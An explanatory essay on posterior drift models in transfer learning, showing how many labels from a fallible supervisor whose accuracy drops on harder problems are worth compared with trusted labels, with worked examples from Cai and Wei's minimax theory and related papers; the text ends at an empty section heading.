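# Posterior drift models of transfer learning, applied to supervisors who are less often right on harder problems

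## What is posterior drift, and how does it describe a supervisor who is sometimes wrong?

Transfer learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with learning one task from data about another. The plentiful data come from a *source*, the task that matters is the *target*, and the theory is about how much the source data are worth for the target. Posterior drift is one way in which the two can differ. The items to classify stay the same, while the probability of each label, given the item, changes. ("Posterior" is the statistician's word for the probability of a label once one has looked at the item.)

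Throughout, we use the example of a supervisor who reads proposed solutions to problems and labels each one correct or incorrect. A student model, which at first can't tell good solutions from bad, trains on these labels. We hope it learns to recognise correct solutions rather than to predict the supervisor's labels, which are sometimes wrong. In transfer learning terms, the supervisor's labels are the source and the true labels are the target. The number of supervisor labels, n_S, is usually large. The number of trusted labels, n_T, is small or zero. Trusted labels might come from a panel that checks every line of a solution.

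### Two probabilities for every problem

A *problem* is a question together with its proposed solution, and x denotes its features, meaning whatever the student can observe about it. Label 1 means correct and label 0 means incorrect. η_T(x) is the probability that the solution in a problem with features x is correct, and η_S(x) is the probability that the supervisor marks it correct. Statisticians call both of these regression functions.

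A solution is either right or wrong, but the probability η_T(x) can fall between 0 and 1 because the features x are often only a summary of the solution, such as its length, its techniques, and whether its final answer passes a numerical check. Two solutions with the same summary can differ in correctness. If x recorded everything about the solution, η_T(x) would be 0 or 1. If 70 out of 100 solutions with features x are correct, η_T(x) is 0.7.

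The *Bayes classifier* is the best possible rule given only the features x. It answers "correct" when η_T(x) is above 1/2 and "incorrect" otherwise. Even this rule is wrong 30% of the time where η_T(x) is 0.7, so the theory measures a classifier by its *excess error*, which is how much more often it errs on true labels than the Bayes classifier does. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, write the excess error as an average over all problems, in which a problem counts |2η_T(x) − 1| if the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier and zero otherwise. A disagreement therefore counts for little where η_T(x) is close to 1/2. It counts 0.04 where η_T(x) is 0.52, compared with 0.8 where η_T(x) is 0.9.

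### How fast a student can learn

The number of labels needed to reduce the excess error depends on the situation, which the student does not know in advance, so statisticians usually look at the worst case. They fix a family of possible situations, judge each method by its excess error in the situation where it does worst, and look for the method for which this error is smallest. The *minimax rate* is how fast that method's worst-case excess error shrinks as the number of labels grows. Two numbers, along with the number of features d, describe the family.

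*Smoothness*, written β, measures how gradually η_T changes from one problem to its neighbours. The condition is that |η_T(x) − η_T(x′)| is at most C times the distance between x and x′ raised to the power β, for some constant C. Take C = 1 and two solutions at distance 0.01. With β = 1 their probabilities of being correct differ by at most 0.01. With β = 1/2 they may differ by 0.1, and a label on one solution is then a much poorer guide to the other. (Audibert and Tsybakov also allow β above 1, where η_T must lie close to a polynomial around every point.)

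The *margin exponent* α measures how rare near-ties are. The share of problems on which η_T is within t of 1/2, without equalling it, must be at most a constant times t^α. Suppose there is a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and η_T(x) = x. Then 10% of problems have η_T within 0.05 of 1/2, and 5% have it within 0.025. Halving the band halves the share, so α is 1. Now suppose that η_T(x) = 1/2 + 4(x − 1/2)³, which is flatter near 1/2. About 46% of problems then fall within 0.05 of 1/2 and 37% within 0.025, which corresponds to α = 1/3. α = 0 places no restriction on η_T, and α = ∞ means that η_T stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2.

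With n_T trusted labels and nothing else, and with problems spread fairly evenly over the feature space, the minimax rate that Audibert and Tsybakov established is

n_T^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

With β = 1, α = 1 and two features, the exponent is −1/2, so halving the worst-case excess error takes four times as many labels. It takes sixteen times as many with two features and no margin condition (α = 0), and sixty-four times as many with α = 1 and ten features. Trusted labels are expensive, so collecting sixty-four times as many is rarely an option. This makes a large set of cheaper, less reliable marks attractive.

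### Changing the problems and changing the labelling rule

Whether the cheap marks help depends on how source and target differ. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of problems changes but the labelling rule does not, so a given x has the same probability of label 1 as before. In the standard example, a research team builds a disease classifier from volunteers in a clinical study and then applies it to the general public, who differ from the volunteers in age and health, though presumably the same symptoms still point to the same disease. Under *posterior drift*, the problems keep their distribution but the labelling rule changes, so η_S and η_T are different functions. *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (2025) lists both among the three usual structural assumptions. The third is label drift, under which the overall proportion of correct solutions changes,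 but the distribution of features within the correct solutions, and within the incorrect ones, stays the same.

A supervisor who is sometimes wrong is a case of posterior drift, because the supervisor's marks and the correct marks apply to the same solutions. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) explicitly treats the noisy labels as the source domain and the true labels as the target domain. Older work describes the same situation with flip probabilities, the chances that a true 1 becomes a 0 or a true 0 becomes a 1, and Zhu and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent. Theorems about posterior drift therefore also apply to wrong labels, whatever caused the errors.

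Going from easy problems to hard ones under the same supervisor is covariate shift, though it can look as if the labelling has got worse. Suppose that one supervisor labels everything and is right on 95% of easy problems and 65% of hard ones. The supervisor's overall accuracy is 89% on a batch that is four-fifths easy and 71% on a batch that is four-fifths hard. The supervisor treats each problem the same way in both batches, so the drop comes only from the mix of problems. The posterior drift is the gap between the supervisor's labels and the truth, which exists within each batch and is wider on the hard problems.

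This holds only if the features include whatever makes a problem hard. Otherwise, easy and hard problems can share the same x, and a change in the proportion of hard problems will change η_S(x) even though the supervisor has not changed.

Both kinds of shift can happen together. A student that trains on marked easy problems and then has to judge hard ones faces both a new mix of problems and an unreliable labeller. Scott (2018) named this combination "covariate shift with posterior drift" in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*.

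Research on AI supervision also uses the term posterior drift. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) apply it to training a strong language model on a weaker model's outputs. But their source is the strong model's output before it is adapted to the task, and the weak model's labels are a distorted view of the target. Their results are therefore not about how a supervisor's marks relate to the truth.

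### Tying the supervisor to the truth

Posterior drift alone promises nothing. A supervisor who marked solutions by their handwriting would also be an instance of it, and no quantity of such marks would help. Some assumption has to connect η_S with η_T, and the simplest is

η_S(x) = g(η_T(x)), with g strictly increasing.

The function g is the *link function*. It can stretch and squeeze the true probabilities but never reorder them.

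Scott used this assumption and interpreted it as a model of human annotators, who become more likely to write down a 1 as the true label becomes more likely to be 1. For this interpretation, Scott cites *Learning from Weak Teachers* (Urner, Ben David and Shamir, 2012), where cheap labels are likely to be right in regions where nearly everything has the same label, and may get worse near the boundary between classes. A person grading solutions plausibly behaves this way, mostly failing hopeless attempts, mostly passing polished and complete ones, and wavering on those in between.

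An increasing link is enough to rank solutions from most to least likely to be correct, which is roughly how Scott used it, but not to decide whether a given solution is correct. Suppose a lenient supervisor passes 40% of incorrect solutions and fails only 10% of correct ones, whatever the problem. Scott's appendix shows that when flip rates depend only on the true label, g is a straight line, here η_S = 0.4 + 0.5·η_T. The line is increasing, as the model requires, but it reaches 1/2 at η_T = 0.2. Every solution with η_T between 0.2 and 0.5 is therefore probably wrong and probably passes. A student that learned to imitate this supervisor perfectly would pass all of them.

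Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, rule this out by also requiring g(1/2) = 1/2. Then η_S and η_T always lie on the same side of 1/2, a condition that can go by the name of *sign agreement*: on every problem, the supervisor's likelier answer is the right one. (Their full model drops the link function and keeps sign agreement, together with a bound, the relative signal exponent, on how weak the supervisor's signal may be compared with the true one.)

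Cai and Wei's main motivation was crowdsourcing. A company that needs labels for images or translations can get many from anonymous online workers and a few from experts, whose time is expensive. Both groups label the same items, but with different accuracy. Cai and Wei defend sign agreement by saying that the workers' answers "should be no worse than random guessing". That is hard to dispute for workers on average, but the model assumes it for every problem, which is a much stronger assumption. A supervisor who is right 80% of the time overall may still be wrong more often than right on some kinds of problem, and the overall figure would not show this.

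### The simplest case: constant flips

Suppose that the supervisor reports the wrong label with probability ν, the same on every problem and for both labels, and that ν is below 1/2. There are two ways for a solution to get a mark of "correct". Either it is correct and the supervisor reports this faithfully, or it is incorrect and the supervisor slips. So

η_S(x) = (1 − ν)·η_T(x) + ν·(1 − η_T(x)),

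and subtracting 1/2 from both sides and collecting terms gives

η_S(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ν)·(η_T(x) − 1/2).

The factor 1 − 2ν is positive, so sign agreement holds everywhere. With ν = 0.3 the factor is 0.4, so a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.66 and one of 0.4 becomes 0.46. Both move closer to 0.5 but stay on the same side of it. The Bayes classifier for the supervisor's marks is therefore also the Bayes classifier for the truth. Scott calls this property immunity, because the student can ignore the errors and still learn the best possible rule, given enough data.

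The student can therefore become more accurate than its supervisor. If the features determine whether a solution is correct, a student that has learned from enough of these marks will be right every time, even though the supervisor was right only 70% of the time. The supervisor's errors are random among similar problems, so a student that in effect takes a majority vote over those problems averages them out.

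The supervisor's errors do increase the number of marks needed. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) sets out the classical results, which go back to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird in 1988. If each mark is wrong with probability ν, a classifier's rate of disagreement with the marks equals ν + (1 − 2ν) times its true error rate. With ν = 0.3, a student that errs on 10% of problems disagrees with 34% of the marks, and one that errs on 20% disagrees with 38%. The better student still disagrees less often, but the gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to four, and a smaller gap takes more marks to detect. Even a perfect student would disagree with 30% of the marks, so agreement with the supervisor is a poor estimate of accuracy unless ν is known.

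Diochnos presents a theorem on how many labels are enough to learn from when a finite list of candidate classifiers includes a perfect one. The number that suffices grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ν)², where ν is any known upper limit on the flip rate. This is about 1.6 times as many labels as would suffice without errors when ν = 0.1, a little over 6 times as many at 0.3, and 100 times as many at 0.45. At a flip rate of 1/2, the labels are random and no number of them is enough.

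It is hard to believe that people flip labels at a constant rate. Scott objects even to the weaker assumption that flip rates vary but stay below one half. If a correct solution has all the outward features of a wrong one, an annotator who judges by those features will almost certainly mark it wrong, so its flip rate is close to 1. Diochnos points out that human experts find some items harder to label than others, and in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) expect harder items to have noisier labels.

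So we must replace the constant ν with a function of the problem, ν(x) = 1 − a(x), where the *accuracy* a(x) is the probability that the supervisor is right on problem x. Let *difficulty* be a score h that runs from 0 for the easiest problems to 1 for the hardest, and let accuracy fall as h rises. The factor 1 − 2ν was constant and positive, but now it decreases as problems get harder. We therefore need to check whether η_S is still an increasing function of η_T, and whether the supervisor's more likely answer is still the right one on the hardest problems, where ν may approach or exceed 1/2.

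## How many trusted labels is a large set of supervisor labels worth?

When a supervisor's error rate varies from problem to problem, no single factor like 1 − 2ν can describe how much its labels help. Cai and Wei put a floor in its place. Call the distance of a probability from 1/2 its *signal*, so that the true signal is 0.4 where η_T(x) = 0.9 and only 0.02 where η_T(x) = 0.52. Besides sign agreement, their model asks that, for some positive constants C and γ, every problem satisfies

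|η_S(x) − 1/2| ≥ C·|η_T(x) − 1/2|^γ.

The power γ is called the *relative signal exponent*. Above the floor, η_S can change abruptly from one problem to the next, and it need not be a function of η_T. The remaining conditions come from Audibert and Tsybakov's theory. η_T has smoothness β (here at most 1) and margin exponent α, and both sets of labels cover the same region of the feature space, with neither leaving any part of it nearly empty.

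### What γ means for a supervisor

When γ = 1, the supervisor keeps at least a fixed fraction C of the true signal everywhere. The standard example is a supervisor who flips each label with constant probability ν, which gives C = 1 − 2ν.

With γ above 1, the supervisor's signal can fade faster than the true one as problems approach a tie. Take γ = 2 and C = 2, and suppose the supervisor sits exactly on the floor. It is then perfect where η_T = 1. Where η_T is 0.9, η_S is 0.82, which is still useful. But 0.6 becomes 0.52 and 0.51 becomes 0.5002. This supervisor handles clear-cut solutions well and is close to tossing a coin on finely balanced ones. (Whether falling accuracy on hard problems produces such a γ depends on whether the hard problems are also the near-ties, which is a separate matter.)

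A fallible supervisor can have a γ below 1, which means that its labels are more decisive than the truth. With γ = 1/2 and C = 0.71, for example, a true probability of 0.6 becomes 0.72 in the supervisor's labels. A γ below 1 can arise when the supervisor sees only the summary x, as the student does, and nearly always gives the answer that is usually right for solutions with that summary. If 60% of those solutions are correct, the supervisor passes nearly all of them, so it is wrong about nearly 40%. Yet a single label from this supervisor almost always reveals the Bayes classifier's answer, while a single trusted label reveals it only 60% of the time. The supervisor's accuracy therefore does not determine how much the student can learn from its labels, and, as Cai and Wei point out, a source label is worth more than a target label when γ is below 1.

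### The exchange rate

Cai and Wei proved that the minimax rate under these conditions is

(n_S^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)) + n_T)^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

Without the first term, this is the rate for trusted labels alone. The supervisor's labels change it only by adding n_S^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)) to n_T, so they are worth that many trusted labels. This number is their *effective sample size*. Even with no trusted labels, the excess error shrinks to zero as n_S grows.

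A short calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the student has only supervisor labels, and judges a new problem by taking the majority label among the k most similar labelled problems. This can fail in two ways.

First, the neighbours may be too different from the new problem. The k nearest of n_S points in d dimensions lie within a distance of about (k/n_S)^(1/d), within which η_T can change by about t = (k/n_S)^(β/d). If the new problem's true signal is smaller than t, some neighbours may have η_T on the other side of 1/2 and push the vote toward the wrong label. If it is larger than 2t, every neighbour has η_T on the same side as the new problem, with a true signal of at least t.

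Second, the labels are noisy, so an average of k labels typically differs from its expected value by something like 1/√k. Sign agreement and the floor guarantee that this expected value favours the right label by about t^γ, so the majority is reliable once t^γ exceeds 1/√k, which takes about t^(−2γ) neighbours.

Adding neighbours reduces the noise but makes t larger. The best compromise satisfies k = n_S·t^(d/β) and k = t^(−2γ) at once, which gives

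t = n_S^(−β/(2γβ+d)).

The student then gets nearly all problems right except those with a true signal below about t. Under the margin condition, these make up about t^α of all problems, and a mistake on one of them adds about t of excess error, so the total excess error is about t^(1+α). The same formula for t applies to trusted labels, with γ = 1. Setting the two values of t equal shows that n_S supervisor labels are worth n_S^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)) trusted ones.

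### A million supervisor labels

The table applies these formulas to a million supervisor labels with β = 1, leaving out all constants. The last column uses α = 1.

| Features d | γ | Neighbours to average | Signal t below which the student may err | Equivalent trusted labels | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 2 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 10,000 | 0.010 |
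| 2 | 3 | 32,000 | 0.18 | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.32 | 1,000,000 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 2 | 52 | 0.37 | 139,000 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 3 | 178 | 0.42 | 32,000 | 0.18 |

With two features, raising γ from 1 to 3 reduces the value of a million supervisor labels by 99.9%. Returns also diminish at γ = 3, because n_S supervisor labels are equivalent to only √n_S trusted ones, so matching 10,000 trusted labels takes a hundred million supervisor labels. A team that already has 5,000 trusted labels would gain rather little from a million supervisor labels of this kind.

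With ten features, moving from γ = 1 to γ = 2 lowers the value of the supervisor labels by about 97%, a smaller loss than with two features. The loss is smaller because in high dimensions a slightly wider neighbourhood contains many more problems. The student needs about five times as many neighbours with ten features, and it finds them by increasing t by only 18%. With two features it needs ten times as many, and t has to triple.

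With ten features, a weak supervisor does less harm because the student learns slowly from any labels, but the student's results are worse overall. Signals cannot exceed 0.5, and even with a million perfectly trusted labels, the student is unreliable on problems with a signal below about 0.32.

The theorem describes only how fast the error shrinks, so it omits constants that matter. A method whose error is always ten times larger has the same rate. One constant can be restored heuristically. If the supervisor's average leans by C·t^γ instead of t^γ, we replace n_S with C²·n_S in the calculation. A supervisor who flips 45% of labels has γ = 1 and C = 0.1, so a million of its labels are worth about 10,000 trusted ones, not the million shown in the table. This hundredfold reduction is the factor 1/(1 − 2ν)² from the theory of constant flips. Labels from two supervisors with the same γ can therefore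 be worth very different amounts, and γ mainly describes what happens as labels accumulate.

### Why a cleverer method cannot beat the rate

Nearest neighbours is a simple method, but Cai and Wei show that even a more sophisticated one can't extract more from the same labels in the worst case. They prove this by constructing a family of situations in which every method does poorly at least once.

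Suppose many small balls of radius r are scattered over the feature space, and η_S and η_T both equal 1/2 everywhere outside them. A coin is tossed for each ball. On heads, η_T rises above 1/2 by about r^β inside the ball, the most the smoothness condition permits, and η_S rises by about r^(γβ), the least the model allows given the rise in η_T. On tails, they fall below 1/2 by the same respective amounts. Every combination of heads and tails satisfies the model's conditions, and the student is not told which one holds.

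The labels in one ball carry no information about the coin in another, so the student has to work out each coin separately. A ball holds a share of about r^d of the problems, so it receives about n_S·r^d supervisor labels. Detecting a lean of r^(γβ) takes about r^(−2γβ) labels. If r is slightly too small for a ball to receive that many, the student can do little better than guess in every ball. A wrong guess raises the chance of error on each problem in the ball by about r^β, and the margin condition limits the balls' total share of the problems to about r^(αβ), so the excess error is at least of the order r^(β(1+α)). Setting the two label counts equal and solving for r gives the exponent from before. The same argument applies to trusted labels with γ = 1. Assouad's lemma, a standard tool, adds up the failures over all the balls.

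The bound comes from an extremely unfavourable construction, in which the supervisor is as weak as the model allows wherever it matters and nothing the student learns in one place helps in another. The bound doesn't cover a student that already knows something about the subject, because such a student faces a smaller set of possible situations.

### Combining the two kinds of labels

When there are also trusted labels, simply pooling everything would let the supervisor's labels swamp them. Cai and Wei's classifier takes the nearest k_S supervisor labels and the nearest k_T trusted labels, gives each kind its own weight, and answers "correct" if the weighted average is above 1/2. Let N be the total effective number of trusted labels and δ = N^(−β/(2β+d)), which plays the role of t. The settings are

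k_S = n_S·δ^(d/β), k_T = n_T·δ^(d/β), with weights δ^γ for a supervisor label and δ for a trusted one.

Both sets of neighbours therefore lie within about the same distance. The weights equal the signal in each kind of label on a problem with a true signal of δ, again ignoring C. Weighting noisy votes by their signal makes the combined lean as large as possible relative to the noise.

Suppose there are 10,000 trusted labels and a million supervisor labels with γ = 2, and that there are two features and β = 1. The supervisor labels are worth 10,000 trusted ones, so N is 20,000 and δ is about 0.084. The classifier averages about 7,000 supervisor labels and 70 trusted ones, giving each trusted label about twelve times the weight of a supervisor label.

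To use these settings, one has to know β and γ, and in practice nobody does. Cai and Wei therefore give an adaptive version, which needs neither of them, nor α. It starts from the new problem and adds one neighbour at a time from the combined set of labels. After each addition it calculates

k_S·(supervisor average − 1/2)² + k_T·(trusted average − 1/2)²,

which measures how strongly the labels lean compared with their noise. If the two averages fall on opposite sides of 1/2, it uses the larger of the two terms. Once the result exceeds (d + 3)·log(n_S + n_T), it stops and answers in the direction of the lean. If the result never gets that high, it uses the neighbourhood where the result was highest.

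With a million supervisor labels, no trusted ones and two features, the threshold is about 69. If all the neighbours have the same label, the procedure stops after 277 of them. If 90% agree, it needs about 430, and if 60% agree, about 6,900. The threshold is high enough that noise alone is very unlikely to cross it, for any problem and any number of neighbours. With a weaker supervisor, the procedure uses more neighbours before stopping, so it doesn't need to know γ.

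The guarantee is weaker, with n_S and n_T each divided by log(n_S + n_T). Taken at face value, this reduces the 10,000 equivalent labels at γ = 2 with two features to about 1,700.

A student can adapt to γ without finding out its value. Because γ depends on how the supervisor's labels relate to the truth, it can't be estimated from those labels alone. A student without trusted labels may learn at nearly the best possible rate without being able to tell how accurate it has become.

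The experiments with these classifiers provide little evidence about weak supervisors. Cai and Wei set γ to 0.3 in all their simulations, which makes the source labels much stronger than the target ones. Where η_T is 0.53, for example, η_S is 0.85. Their method beat both pooling and using the target labels alone, but it did so by exploiting an unusually good source. They also tested the adaptive version on telling farmland from forest in satellite data, using 50 expert labels and between 25 and 800 crowdsourced ones. It beat an existing adaptive method that pools all the labels, most clearly with 100 to 400 crowdsourced labels. This task is closer to the case of a fallible supervisor, though the test set had only 166 pixels.

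All of this relies on sign agreement, meaning that the supervisor's more likely answer is the correct one. Where it isn't, the adaptive procedure can cross its threshold and stop at the wrong answer. Fan, Gao and Klusowski (2023), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Unreliable Source Data*, allow such failures and find that source labels improve the rate only if there are enough of them and the failures near ties contribute little error. The value of the labels can also have a ceiling. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, study a case in which the source's boundary between the two classes may be tilted away from the true one. With signal strength s and tilt τ, n_S source labels are worth s²/(1/n_S + τ²) target labels, up to a constant. For s = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, this formula never exceeds 100, however large n_S is, whereas in Cai and Wei's model the value grows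 without limit.

### Several supervisors

Cai and Wei extend the formula to several supervisors with different exponents. If supervisor i provides n_i labels and has exponent γ_i, the total effective number of labels is n_T plus the sum of n_i^((2β+d)/(2γ_i·β+d)) over all supervisors.

With β = 1 and two features again, a million labels from a supervisor with γ = 3 add the equivalent of 1,000 trusted labels. A hundred thousand from a supervisor with γ = 2 add about 2,150, and 5,000 from one with γ = 1 add 5,000, more than the other two combined.

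The amount one supervisor adds doesn't depend on who else is labelling. This follows from the assumption that all the samples are independent. If two supervisors label the same solutions and tend to make mistakes on the same ones, for instance because one copies from the other, the sum overstates what the second one adds.

### When the supervisor's labels vary smoothly

Cai and Wei require η_T to be smooth but not η_S. Liu, Li and Shang (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, give η_S a smoothness of its own, β_S, and write β_T for that of the truth. With no trusted labels, they find that the rate stays the same as long as β_S is at most γβ_T. Above that point it improves to

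n_S^(−(1+α)β_S/(γ(2β_S+d))).

A supervisor might go by general impression and mark similar solutions similarly, even where a small detail decides whether a solution is correct. Then η_S is smooth and η_T is jagged. The floor still implies that η_T must be close to 1/2 wherever η_S is. The student can therefore learn the smooth η_S from wide neighbourhoods and choose its answer by which side of 1/2 η_S falls on.

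The gain can be large. Suppose β_T = 1/4, β_S = 1, γ = 2 and α = 0, with two features. With a million supervisor labels, the excess error is about 0.18 by this formula and 0.32 by Cai and Wei's, again ignoring constants. At Cai and Wei's rate, reaching 0.18 would take a thousand times as many labels. But both smoothness values are at most 1 in this theory, so if β_T is 1, a supervisor with γ of 1 or more can't be smooth enough to produce any gain.

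When trusted labels are available and β_S is above γβ_T, Liu and colleagues establish the exact rate only if the supervisor's signal is also at most a constant times |η_T − 1/2|^γ. They also offer a quicker adaptive classifier, which tries as many neighbourhoods as there are labels in the larger set instead of in both sets together. Its guarantee is weaker by a squared logarithm, but in their simulations it was almost exactly as accurate as Cai and Wei's method.

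### When imperfect labels leave the rate unchanged

*Classification with imperfect training labels*, by Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), approaches the question through flip rates. Let ρ₀(x) be the probability that the supervisor passes an incorrect solution and ρ₁(x) the probability that it fails a correct one. Both may vary with the problem. The best rule for the supervisor's labels is also the best rule for the truth if, on every problem that is not an exact tie, ρ₀ + ρ₁ < 1 and

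(ρ₁ − ρ₀) / ((2η_T − 1)(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)) < 1.

The second condition limits how far the supervisor's two error rates can differ, and the limit tightens as η_T approaches 1/2. The lenient supervisor from the previous section, with ρ₀ = 0.4 and ρ₁ = 0.1, violates this condition exactly when η_T is between 0.2 and 0.5.

A stronger result holds if ρ₀ + ρ₁ never exceeds some 2ρ* below 1 and the ratio never exceeds some a* below 1. Any classifier's excess error in predicting the true labels is then at most its excess error in predicting the supervisor's labels, divided by (1 − 2ρ*)(1 − a*). Rearranging the definitions shows that this is the γ = 1 case of Cai and Wei's floor, with C = (1 − 2ρ*)(1 − a*).

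For nearest neighbours, Cannings and colleagues work out the constants as well as the rates. They assume, among other things, that η_T has two well-behaved derivatives near ties, that there are at least five features, and that near ties the flip rates depend only on η_T, in the same way for both labels. The excess error is then approximately a noise term proportional to 1/k plus a term for unlike neighbours proportional to (k/n_S)^(4/d). Wrong labels affect only the noise term. If the supervisor flips every label with probability ρ, that term grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)². With k adjusted to suit, the student's excess error is (1 − 2ρ)^(−8/(d+4)) times what the same number of true labels would give. With ten features and 30% of labels flipped, the excess error is only about 1.7 times as large.

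Wrong labels can even help the student when the supervisor's errors favour the likelier answer, because they make the signal slightly stronger than the true one. Suppose the supervisor passes 10% of incorrect solutions where η_T is 0.5, 13% where it is 0.6 and 7% where it is 0.4, and rejects 10%, 7% and 13% of correct solutions at the same three points. Where η_T is 0.6, the supervisor then passes 93% of correct solutions and 13% of incorrect ones, so η_S is 0.61. With ten features, the student's excess error is about 5% lower than with true labels. This is a milder form of the effect seen with γ below 1.

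Robustness to wrong labels depends on the learning method. Cannings and colleagues show that support vector machines, a type of classifier, keep their guaranteed rate under similar conditions. Linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and draws a straight boundary between them, is generally not robust. Even when every label is equally likely to be flipped, adding more labels does not correct its boundary unless the two classes are equally common or lie one particular distance apart.

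The bound on ρ₀ + ρ₁ matters most for a supervisor who struggles with hard problems. If both labels have the same flip rate, the bound requires the supervisor's accuracy to stay above some fixed level greater than 1/2 on every problem. A supervisor whose accuracy falls to 1/2 as problems get harder does not meet this requirement, however accurate the labels are on easier problems.

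## Does accuracy that falls with difficulty fit the model?

Whether such accuracy fits the model depends on what makes a problem hard. Some problems are hard because the two labels are almost equally likely. Suppose the supervisor picks the better of two answers to a question instead of marking one solution. Label 1 now means that the first answer is better, and a trusted label is one expert's choice. If 52 out of 100 experts would choose the first answer, η_T is 0.52, and no supervisor can predict a single expert's choice much better than a coin toss. Other problems are hard even though the correct label is definite. A hundred-line proof with one hidden error is incorrect, and anyone who finds the error will agree, but a supervisor may well miss it.

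The word "difficulty" usually covers both ambiguity and length. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide labelling errors into parts that come from the item, the annotator's lasting habits and passing circumstances such as fatigue. The item's part includes both ambiguous sentences ("There is a bird in a cage that can talk") and long documents full of technical detail. In a posterior drift model, ambiguity moves η_T itself toward 1/2, at least if different readers can be right to give different labels, a possibility that Chew and colleagues model separately. Length leaves η_T at 0 or 1 and affects only η_S.

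### When the truth is nearly a tie

The Bradley–Terry model is a standard model of comparisons, which statisticians use to rank chess players and AI developers use to train language models on people's preferences. Each answer has a quality score, and the log-odds that the first answer wins, log(η_T/(1 − η_T)), equal its score minus the other answer's score. Equal scores give log-odds of 0, and a 0.9 probability of winning corresponds to log-odds of about 2.2.

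Imagine a supervisor who judges quality as the experts do, only less sharply, so that

log-odds of η_S = k × (log-odds of η_T), with k between 0 and 1.

With k = 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75. A probability of 0.6 becomes 0.55, and a probability of 0.5 does not change.

This supervisor meets Cai and Wei's floor with γ = 1 and C = k. If L is the true log-odds, the true signal is ½·tanh(L/2) and the supervisor's is ½·tanh(kL/2). For positive L, the tanh curve rises from zero and gets steadily flatter, so multiplying L by k leaves at least a fraction k of the signal. The same holds for negative L by symmetry. Near a tie, where L is close to zero, the curve is almost straight and the fraction approaches k, so no larger C would work. The constant gets worse, but the rate doesn't change. By the rough rule of replacing n_S with C²·n_S, a million labels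 from a supervisor with k = 0.5 are about as useful as 250,000 trusted ones.

Yet this supervisor's accuracy, measured against the experts, falls all the way to 50%. If the supervisor and an expert choose independently, they agree with probability 1/2 + 2(η_S − 1/2)(η_T − 1/2). For k = 0.5 this gives:

| η_T | η_S | Supervisor agrees with an expert | Two experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 90% | 98% |
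| 0.9 | 0.75 | 70% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 54% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

When η_T is 0.6, two experts agree barely more often than the supervisor and an expert do, so the low agreement comes mostly from the question rather than the supervisor. It also matters little, because the excess error gives a small weight to problems that divide experts this closely.

γ is also 1 for any increasing link function that passes through 1/2 with a positive slope. Near-ties give a larger γ only if the link's slope is zero there. For example, η_S − 1/2 = 4(η_T − 1/2)³ has γ = 3. It turns 0.9 into 0.76 but 0.6 into 0.504, as if the supervisor barely noticed small differences in quality. If the supervisor can't perceive differences below some threshold, η_S is 1/2 on a band around η_T = 1/2, and no γ is large enough.

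### A supervisor who leans to one side

Now add a constant b to the supervisor's log-odds:

log-odds of η_S = k × (log-odds of η_T) + b.

The supervisor's likelier answer now changes where the true log-odds are −b/k instead of 0. With k = b = 0.5, that is −1, or η_T = 0.27. When η_T is between 0.27 and 0.5, most experts prefer the second answer but the supervisor usually picks the first. Problems where the supervisor's likelier answer is wrong form the *reversed region*, and ε is their share of all problems. If η_T is spread evenly between 0 and 1, ε is 23%. A student that imitates this supervisor perfectly errs 30% of the time, while the best possible rule errs 25%, and more supervisor labels will not close the gap.

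A given lean b does more harm when the supervisor's perceptiveness k is lower, because the shift is b/k. With b = 0.5, the reversed region starts at η_T = 0.38 if k = 1 and at η_T = 0.12 if k = 0.25.

Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, found that a straight line on the log-odds scale describes well how people distort probabilities and frequencies when they estimate them by eye, recall them from memory or use them in risky decisions. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* applies the same formula to people's confidence in their own judgments. It writes the intercept as (1 − k) times the log-odds of a fixed point p₀, the one probability that people report without distortion. When k is below 1, people overestimate probabilities below p₀ and underestimate those above it, so sign agreement requires p₀ = 1/2. In the example with k = b = 0.5,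 p₀ is 0.73.

People differ in the shape of the distortion. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people reported the relative frequency shown in the last display of a sequence. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, but a few did the reverse.

These experiments measure numerical estimates, whereas a supervisor gives a label. The formula carries over in full only if the supervisor picks the first answer as often as their own estimate implies. A supervisor who always picks the answer that seems likelier would have η_S equal to 0 on one side of the crossing point and 1 on the other. But the crossing point and the reversed region would be the same.

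Some leans are easy to remove, such as a supervisor's tendency to favour whichever answer comes first on the page. If we randomise the order and record which answer won, the lean helps each answer equally often, so η_S returns to 1/2 at a tie. With k = b = 0.5, the supervisor still retains about 47% of the true signal near ties, compared with 50% without the lean.

Swapping the answers can't remove a bias toward the longer one, since each answer keeps its length. If this bias again adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the supervisor usually picks the longer answer even when its chance of being better is as low as 0.27. A single link function also no longer relates η_S to η_T, because two comparisons can have the same η_T but different η_S if the answers differ in length in only one of them.

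### When the truth is definite

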